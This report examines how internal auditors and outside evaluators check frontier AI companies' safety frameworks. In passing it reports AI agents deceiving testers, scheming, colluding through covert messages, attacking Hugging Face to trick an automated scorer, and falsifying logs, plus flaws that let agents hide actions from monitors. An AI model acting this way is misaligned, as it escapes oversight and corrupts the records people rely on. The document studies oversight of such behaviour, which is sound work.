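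## How does an internal audit of a safety framework work?

The committees and advisory groups inside AI companies depend on information from the people they oversee. An internal audit function would give directors information from people who had no part in the decisions. Most detailed writing on how to audit a safety framework consists of proposals that adapt practices from other industries, and there is little public experience to test them against.

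### What auditors might find

Schuett argues that auditors could find weaknesses in how a company tests its models. The company might never test for some dangerous capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, what other developers look for. Auditors could also try to predict later test results from an early set. If the predictions often failed, executives would know to rely less on the tests. Auditors with enough technical skill might even check whether a model can deceive its testers.

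He also suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge generous interpretations. This could have helped in the invented case of the biological weapons test, where the research lead left out the higher score. But it is close to what risk staff do. An auditor who argued about the score in the meeting would later have to assess a decision they helped shape.

An internal audit could also cover security. Schuett cites a report by the research organisation RAND which suggested that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most capable attackers. Auditors could check whether the company follows recognised security standards and hire outside hackers to look for weaknesses.

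Auditors would read documents, interview staff and attend meetings to see whether people take the safety framework's rules seriously. They could then correct any false impression the board has. Directors might believe, for example, that the framework works well when the company never put parts of it into practice.

Schuett argues for using internal auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers by describing a hypothetical engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the matter to the board. Because they work for the company, the engineer could show them details that would be dangerous to publish. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit doesn't usually do this, and it would work only if employees trusted the auditors to keep their names from management.

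### Planning the audits

Auditors can't check everything, so they first decide what to examine. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) set out the general procedure, and Gomez and colleagues show how it might work at a frontier developer.

Auditors begin by learning how the company works, what it is trying to achieve and how much risk the board will accept. They then list the main risks and rank them by likelihood and impact. In an illustrative list by Gomez and colleagues, theft of a model by a foreign state and misuse of a model for a catastrophic cyberattack each score 15. A test that misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and employees' misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. Management usually has its own list of risks, but under the standards, auditors should rely on it only if they have concluded that the company manages risk effectively.

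Next, the auditors trace how each risk could lead to harm and note the controls along the way. For the cyberattack, these include the test that should reveal the capability, the filter that should block harmful answers, the monitoring that should spot misuse, and the team that should contain an attack. The decision to release the model is another point to examine. The audit universe is the profession's term for everything the auditors could examine.

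The head of audit chooses the subjects from this list where the most risk seems to remain despite the existing controls. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days of work to the tests for cyber capabilities, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response, spread over three quarters of a year.

The board must approve the audit plan. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the head of audit must explain why the plan leaves out any high-risk subject and how a lack of staff or money limits the work. The plan should also list the audits that the team would do next if it had more resources, so directors who refuse the money will have been told what won't be audited.

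### Models, systems and governance

An audit can examine the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, or the people who make decisions about it. Gomez and colleagues compare these three levels using their judgment, because they had no measurements.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
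| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, protection against theft | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, what they know, how they hear about problems | Slowly | Low | Low |

Findings about a model go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the company keeps changing the model. Monitoring and access controls change more slowly. Decision-making powers usually change least, although this may be less true of AI companies. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, which could easily disrupt reporting lines.

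Audits of a company's governance cost the least and their findings stay valid the longest, but they examine the technology least directly. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had lists of risks and policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses that the attackers then used. An audit of its governance documents alone might have found little wrong.

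The other levels have gaps too. A system audit can show whether the company would notice someone getting around a model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. A model audit gives no protection against someone stealing the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three levels. They rate the findings of a combined audit as slow to go out of date, because a check at one level can reveal a failure at another. That rating seems generous, since the part of the audit that tests the model would become outdated as quickly as it would on its own.

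### How often to audit

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Yearly audits may suit a frontier developer's governance and its more stable security systems. They suit model tests less well, because the computing power used to train notable AI systems has roughly doubled every six months.

Even in high-risk industries, companies rarely run full audits every quarter, because each one takes weeks of both the auditors' and the audited team's time. Gomez and colleagues would reserve full quarterly audits for the fastest-moving risks, or for periods after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's capabilities.

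A narrower review, started at short notice, takes six to eight weeks. That is still about half the average gap between major releases, so a review that began when a worrying result appeared could easily finish after the launch. Software can check some controls continuously, such as who has access to an unreleased model. This software costs a lot to set up, handles sensitive data, and needs someone to check that it works.

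Gomez and colleagues think frontier developers should revisit their audit plans during the year, for instance every quarter. Frequent revisions take relatively few resources, mainly the head of audit's time. They can also matter because risks change quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks in which criminals used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work, so a plan written that summer might by then have had the risks in the wrong order.

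### Who does the work and what they can see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do the whole audit, or keep a small internal team and bring in specialists. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may say that the company is judging its own work. A company might also recruit auditors from its safety teams, but they would be checking controls they had recently designed unless they waited for a time before auditing those controls.

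An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies. But it must learn how the developer works, it needs access to sensitive information, and it may hope to sell the same client other services. The British online bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement. A permanent head of audit controls the plan and answers to the board, while outside specialists help with subjects such as cybersecurity. Internal staff can handle the most sensitive evidence themselves. The arrangement needs clear rules about who is responsible for each finding, or each side may assume the other has checked something.

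What the auditors can conclude depends on what they can see. Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds:

- **Structural information** includes organisation charts, policies and board minutes. It shows who is supposed to decide.
- **Procedural information** describes how staff are supposed to carry out a policy, such as the instructions for running a test.
- **Operational information** comes from interviews, incident records and internal messages, and shows what people actually do.
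- **Technical information** includes system logs, raw test results and the model itself.

In the biological weapons example, an organisation chart would show that the chief scientific officer approved the launch, and the testing instructions might cover how to report several scores. Neither document would show that the research lead had left out a score. To find that out, the auditors would need to interview the tester or look at the raw results.

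Access to technical information carries the greatest security risk, because a leak might help someone steal or misuse a model. Without this access, auditors can conclude little about whether the tests and filters work. Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", which needs enough suitable evidence, from "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion based on less evidence. If they can't get the evidence they need for reasonable assurance, they should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

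### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company's framework requires staff to test a model for dangerous capabilities before each internal deployment, which is when employees start using the model in their own work. The company made 40 internal deployments last year. The auditors don't yet know that in 4 of them, employees had access before anyone had tested the model.

The auditors first get a complete list of deployments from the access records rather than the research teams, since a team that forgot a test might also forget to mention the deployment. The Institute of Internal Auditors lets auditors check every case or a sample, as long as the sample is as representative as possible. For each deployment, these auditors plan to compare dates, read the test report and interview the tester. This takes time, so they choose 10 deployments at random.

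To find the chance that the sample contains at least one breach, it is easiest to calculate the chance that it contains none and subtract that from 1:

1 − C(36,10) / C(40,10) ≈ 0.70

The auditors could choose C(40,10), or about 848 million, different groups of 10 from the 40 deployments. Of these, C(36,10), or about 254 million, contain only deployments that followed the rule. Every group is equally likely, so the auditors have a 254/848, or about 30%, chance of missing all four breaches and about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

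A clean sample would be weak evidence that the company had followed its rule. The auditors would have to check 21 deployments to raise their chance of finding a violation above 95%. If the company had broken the rule only once, a sample of 10 would have a 25% chance of including that case. Sampling works well for estimating how common routine errors are, but a single untested model might be the one that matters. The auditors would do best to compare the dates for all 40 deployments with software and keep the sample for the slower reading and interviews.

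Suppose the auditors find one breach in their sample, in which engineers got access to a model on 3 March but the testers did not start until 9 March. The auditors then check the other 30 deployments and find three more breaches of the same kind.

The auditors next look for the cause with the managers involved, mostly by repeatedly asking why. The engineers had the model early because their team lead had switched on access. The lead could do so because the deployment software doesn't check for a test report. The lead also thought no test was due, because the model was a retrained version of one that had already passed, and the framework doesn't define when a retrained model counts as new. The other three cases have the same explanation. Disciplining the lead would not have prevented the next team from making the same mistake.

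The auditors write up the finding under the headings that the standards recommend, and add the agreed repair.

| Part of the finding | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Criteria (what should happen) | Staff test each model for dangerous capabilities before internal deployment |
| Condition (what happened) | In 4 of 40 deployments, employees had access before the test |
| Root cause | The deployment software does not check for a test report, and the framework does not define a new model |
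| Effect | Employees used untested models with access to the company's code; later tests found no dangerous capability |
| Significance | High |
| Repair | Make the software block access without an approved test report, and define when a retrained model needs a new test |
| Owner and date | Head of research infrastructure, 30 June |

Managers might want a lower rating, since the models turned out to be harmless. The auditors could reply that the company was lucky, because nobody knew the models were harmless when the engineers started using them. If the two sides can't agree, each can attach a statement to the report.

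The summary for the board could be short: "The company did not reliably test models before employees used them. It broke its rule in 4 of 40 deployments. Management will change the deployment software by 30 June, and we will test the change in September." Directors can understand this without knowing how the capability tests work.

In September, the auditors try to deploy a dummy model without a test report and confirm that the software blocks it. They also check every deployment since June. If management hasn't made the repair, it must explain why, and the head of audit must judge whether the delay leaves the company with more risk than the board has agreed to accept. If so, the head of audit raises the matter with senior executives, and then with the board if they don't resolve it. The standards let the directors decide what to do next.

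### Perfect adherence to a weak framework

Suppose the company tests every model on time the following year. The auditors check all 40 deployments and find no breaches. But the framework only requires staff to run a test, and has no rule for what must happen if a model fails. The test might cover biological weapons but not hacking. Employees could start using a model that had failed its test, or one that could break into other companies' computers, without violating the framework.

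The framework's rule also covers only deployments, so it might miss dangers that arise during research, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

To check for such weaknesses, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for occasions when the framework stopped or changed a decision, and for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. A framework that has never changed a decision may still be adequate, since the models may have been safe. But directors would have good reason to ask what result would have led to a different decision.

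Auditors would find it harder to judge whether a threshold is in the right place. They could check that the company gave reasons for a 60% limit on a biological weapons test and consulted suitable experts, but only people who know the science can judge whether the limit should be 40%. Schuett recommends that companies commission separate governance audits to assess both whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them. The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess both, though not necessarily through internal audit.

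Internal audit is also tied to how much risk the board has agreed to accept. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the head of audit must raise the issue when management exceeds that amount. If the directors themselves accept too much risk on behalf of people outside the company, an auditor who follows the standards may have no finding to report.

### Objections and replies

Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Writing in 2024, Schuett acknowledged this and added that no audit methods existed for frontier AI and that new ones could quickly go out of date. He suggests that companies teach AI to some experienced auditors and auditing to some AI governance experts. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills needed to examine access controls or incident response. In the invented audit, for example, the auditors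 found the breaches by comparing dates. The shortage of people with both kinds of expertise is much more serious when auditors have to judge whether a capability test works.

Another worry is that audits could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that this would have been good for society and perhaps for the company. To show that rushing can be expensive, he cites Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example isn't very convincing, since an audit of catastrophic risk controls might not have covered ordinary factual errors.

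Gomez and colleagues reply, more practically, that audits of governance and security systems mostly don't have to delay a release. In the invented example, the audit didn't delay any of the company's launches. But it also came too late to prevent any of that year's four breaches, so a company that wants audits to stop dangerous releases will have to accept some delay.

Auditors who can see a company's secrets might leak them. Gomez and colleagues would give general auditors only policies and similar records. Technical specialists would work in a "clean room", a closed computer environment where they can't copy files or reach outside networks, and the company would record what they did. OpenAI has already tried something similar with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, by giving it access to the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and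 at a limited rate. Many checks of adherence would need far less access than this, and the auditors in the invented example needed no access to a model.

An audit can also become a formality, in which staff may learn to produce the right documents and auditors may be content to collect them. Schuett mentions a concern from research on external audit that organisations gain more from being seen to have an audit than from anything the auditors find. Interviews and direct observation make this pretence harder. According to Gomez and colleagues, Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of actual practice found that people systematically failed to follow them. Such audits arguably still depend on auditors being willing to keep asking questions after they have seen the paperwork.

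The most difficult objection is that the auditors may not be independent of the chief executive. The head of audit answers to the board, but the Institute of Internal Auditors considers it good practice for the head of audit to report to the chief executive on administrative matters. This makes it easier to get access to senior people, but it also gives the chief executive informal ways to apply pressure. The institute's standards list warning signs, such as cutting the audit budget, withholding records or pressing auditors to change their findings. The head of audit must tell the board at least once a year whether the function is still independent, and report any interference.

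Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every internal audit function, so he sees outside assessors as an important complement. Independence would be especially hard to maintain at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive also controls who sits on the board. When a company's structure limits the auditors' independence, the standards require the head of audit to document those limits and any safeguards against them. This would alert the directors to the problem, but it wouldn't protect an auditor whom the chief executive wanted to remove.

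## What do outside experts examine, and what has followed from their findings?

External assessors can reassure people who hesitate to rely on a company's own auditors. But these assessors do several different jobs, and a good result in one is only weak evidence of how the others would turn out.

| Task | Access it needs | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model or safeguard | The model, ideally with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible | What this version did under these test conditions |
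| Reviewing a risk report | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and answers from staff | Whether the company's evidence justifies its conclusion, if the evidence is accurate |
| Checking compliance with the safety framework | Internal records, system logs and interviews | Whether the company followed its rules over a certain period |
| Investigating an incident | Complete logs, the staff who dealt with it and, to find the cause, training records | What happened, and perhaps why |

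Outside experts' access varies a great deal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An outsider who confirms a problem the company already knew about may inform the public without telling the company anything new.

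### Testing models and safeguards

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer or user would not want. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before, and advised against releasing that version even within Anthropic. Anthropic described the result in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests.

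Anthropic released a later version to the public that May. It said that it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, that the main cause was the early model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and that further training had mostly fixed this. Apollo's advice therefore matched what the company already knew, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have acted differently without it. Apollo's result applied only to the early version, so finding out whether the fix had worked required new tests.

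The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a clearer effect on OpenAI. From May 2025 it looked for ways around the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to develop biological weapons, including those in ChatGPT agent, a product launched that July that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's account of September 2025, the institute had access to prototypes of the safeguards, models that rarely refuse requests, and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and retrained some of its filters.

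OpenAI apparently learned of these weaknesses from the testing, which also gave it a reason to act. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the institute and its American counterpart as evidence that outsiders can find problems that developers then fix before release. A list of repaired weaknesses does not show how many remain, but if a test keeps finding new ones, the company has good reason to expect more.

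Some testers examine a company's defences against its own models. Developers monitor the AI agents their employees use, in case one does something harmful. In March 2026 METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, did similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents but had an escort on site. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

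OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI, and the two groups had agreed not to reveal on their own whether OpenAI had removed anything from that summary. The summary therefore shows that the monitoring had flaws but gives readers little basis for judging how serious they were.

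### Reviewing a company's own argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how much danger its models pose. METR has reviewed parts of several of them, starting in October 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage. For that review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

METR, for example, reviewed the section of the February 2026 report on the risk that models might automate research and development, which could make AI progress or dangerous science move faster than people could handle. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that the tests were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

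METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the survey. When employees were asked how likely the model was to become able to replace such a researcher within three months, the lowest answer they could choose was "<50%", so sixteen people could all have picked it while believing the chance was 40%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which might have encouraged reassuring answers.

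Five employees initially gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR considered the published statement inaccurate.

METR also objected to the argument's logic. Showing that a model can't do all of a researcher's work doesn't rule out the danger, because the model could still greatly speed up AI development if it ran the experiments while people chose the direction.

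Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. An outside reviewer can thus accept a company's conclusion and still find that the company hasn't shown it to be true. A board told only that METR agreed would miss that second, more useful finding.

METR's review ran from 6 March to 27 April, so it couldn't have affected the release of Opus 4.6, which had been on the market since February. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. The main visible effect was therefore on the published account. Anthropic itself had told METR about the missing answer. In March, METR similarly reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and expected the public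 text to follow the revised one.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated AI research. METR's objection may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic might also have made it for its own reasons.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access for each. For the section on misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions), the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

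The section on automated research received a much deeper review. METR examined about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and says METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

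METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR also says the public risk report understated the acceleration.

The disagreement could affect Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic said in its February report that if it lost confidence that its model couldn't automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. That is a modest requirement, and triggering it wouldn't necessarily delay a model. But if an outside reviewer and management disagreed about whether it applied, that would be a question for the board.

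METR's findings probably did not surprise Anthropic much. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a reply from the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and announce new safety measures. The review's immediate effect was to give the public a less reassuring account than the company's own in August.

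The public can't check much of that account. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The concern is reasonable, because publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But without the evidence, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

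METR has also assessed several developers together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning to study the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. This kind of assessment doesn't depend on the company having written a good risk report first, and assessors who see several companies can notice when one is well behind the others.

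### Checking compliance

None of these reviews was a general check on whether a company had followed its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders do such checks. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

They break the design into six choices:

1. Who conducts the review?
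2. What information can the reviewer use?
3. How does the reviewer judge compliance?
4. What does the company publish about the result?
5. How do the findings affect decisions about developing and deploying models?
6. When does the review take place?

For each choice, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start small. The choice of what information to give the reviewer probably matters most. In the invented example of the biological weapons test, a reviewer who read only the framework and the approval form would conclude that the company had complied. A reviewer who could also interview the tester would have a good chance of learning about the 64% score.

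Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are extra work, damage to the company's reputation if the reviewer finds a breach, and the risk that secrets leak. Leaks are a concern even with careful reviewers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

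Another drawback of outside review may have grown since Homewood and colleagues wrote, because under California's SB 53 a reviewer who documents a breach may also be documenting a violation of the law. That makes the review more valuable to directors, but it gives management a reason to keep the scope narrow or the findings vague.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

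The agents mainly seem to have been looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require. The investigators concluded that an impossible task drives agents to search widely for ways to cheat. A company can act on this finding by removing impossible tasks from a test or watching agents more closely when they face one.

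OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days. It first gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators found that this selection left gaps. OpenAI asked them back twice and supplied more records, bringing the total to six days and about 1,300 records. They substantially revised their account each time.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether the larger set was complete by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they had stopped after two days, they would have had to rely on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had chosen.

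The investigators still had to trust OpenAI on several points. They couldn't search its systems themselves or run the research model that most of the agents used, and they took its word that the records were unredacted. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors and accepted the attackers' point of view too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They think they couldn't have done an investigation of this size in the time without AI help, which is probably true. But because they relied on that help, they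 understand the incident less well than they would a smaller one whose material they could read themselves.

The agreed scope was limited to seven questions about what the agents did, and why, between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, but the investigators didn't examine that earlier period. They also didn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned repairs would work. A director would probably most want to know these things, especially whether staff could have spotted the problem two months earlier.

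In July, METR had described a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder, this would involve trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's countermeasures dealt with the cause. METR thought it could take weeks or months.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI knew about the attack before it brought in the investigators, and it had already slowed frontier development by the time their report appeared on 26 August. The investigation clearly changed the published account, since OpenAI drew on it for its own report, but is harder to connect to any particular repair.

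Preparing for an outside investigation can also uncover incidents that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records. While collecting records to share with METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January.

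*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. METR had not found anything yet, and the company discovered the problem because it had to prepare evidence for someone else.

### Repairs, corrections and releases

The cases differ in what the company knew beforehand and in what it did afterwards.

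| Assessment | Did the company already know? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's test of the early Claude Opus 4 | Largely | Anthropic repaired the model before release, but may have done so anyway |
| UK institute's tests of OpenAI's safeguards | Apparently not | Repairs |
| METR and Redwood's tests of OpenAI's monitoring | Apparently not | Repairs, not verified by the evaluators |
| METR's review of the February risk report | Yes, about the missing answer | An expected correction to the report |
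| METR's review of the August section on automated research | Largely | A less reassuring public account and a promise of further analysis |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Yes, but not every detail | A fuller public account |

Companies seem most likely to fix a weakness that outsiders find when it is specific and they can fix it without giving much up. When outsiders dispute a company's reasoning, the company mostly changes what it publishes. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that an outside finding alone stopped a release. But the sample is small. It is also unusual, because companies have to agree to the work and are more likely to publicise cases in which they responded well. They may also quietly delay or drop some models after bad results.

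### What would count as an audit?

Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for something more demanding than most of this work. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

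The audits' scope is broader than catastrophic risk, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and its internal use of unreleased models, because someone who thoroughly tested only one model could draw the wrong conclusion about the company that runs it. The board would receive the full report even if the public saw only a summary.

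They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days if the company updates a model or the software around it.

The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
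| AAL-2 | Assess risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gain enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the biological weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of test runs and check whether the average was correct. An AAL-2 auditor would have more opportunity to interview the tester and compare the list with the logs. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had deleted a run from the logs. The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard this could be, because the AI agents had falsified some of the records.

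METR's November work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and interviews, but it covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company. By this standard, even the deepest public assessments fall short of a full audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo and other groups that could get more work if companies adopted it. This doesn't make the levels less useful for comparing assessments, but it is a reason to seek independent advice on how much auditing is worth paying for.

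### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

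Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's reports but can't veto its findings on risk. METR can publicly challenge a removal without revealing the information.

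Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already had commercial ties to Anthropic.

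OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, probably not both before spring 2027.

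OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a problem that an employee describes may never appear in a report if it left no written trace.

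Assessments that rely on interviews also depend on employees feeling able to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

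It is too early to judge embedded evaluation by its results. McCandlish said that METR's November report came from a separate project that began before the pledge. The pilot at OpenAI in July and August also came before the pledge, and gave the evaluators much weaker publication rights.

METR finished its review of Opus 4.6 after the model was on sale. Embedded evaluators could avoid this problem because they would already be inside the company. For example, they could see a worrying test result three weeks before a launch and ask about it the same day. Under the terms announced so far, however, the evaluators can only report what they find, and the company still decides whether to launch.

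## Can assessors be independent of the companies that choose and pay them?

Embedded evaluators, like other outside assessors, depend on the company they examine. The company usually chooses the assessors, agrees the questions with them, sets the deadline, offers to pay them and may have a say in what they publish. Each of these can bias what the public hears, even if every assessor is honest.

### How honest assessments can mislead

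The invented company's framework forbids releasing a model that scores 60% or more on a biological weapons test. Suppose the company could hire any of five competent evaluators, whose slightly different prompts and tools would produce scores of 55%, 58%, 61%, 63% and 66%. The average is 60.6%, and three of the five would find the model over the threshold. But the company knows from earlier reports which evaluator's methods tend to produce low scores, so it hires that one, which truthfully reports 55%.

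Short deadlines and limited access can have a similar effect. An evaluator with five days and no search tool may truthfully report finding no dangerous capability, and readers may not realize how little the evaluator could have found.

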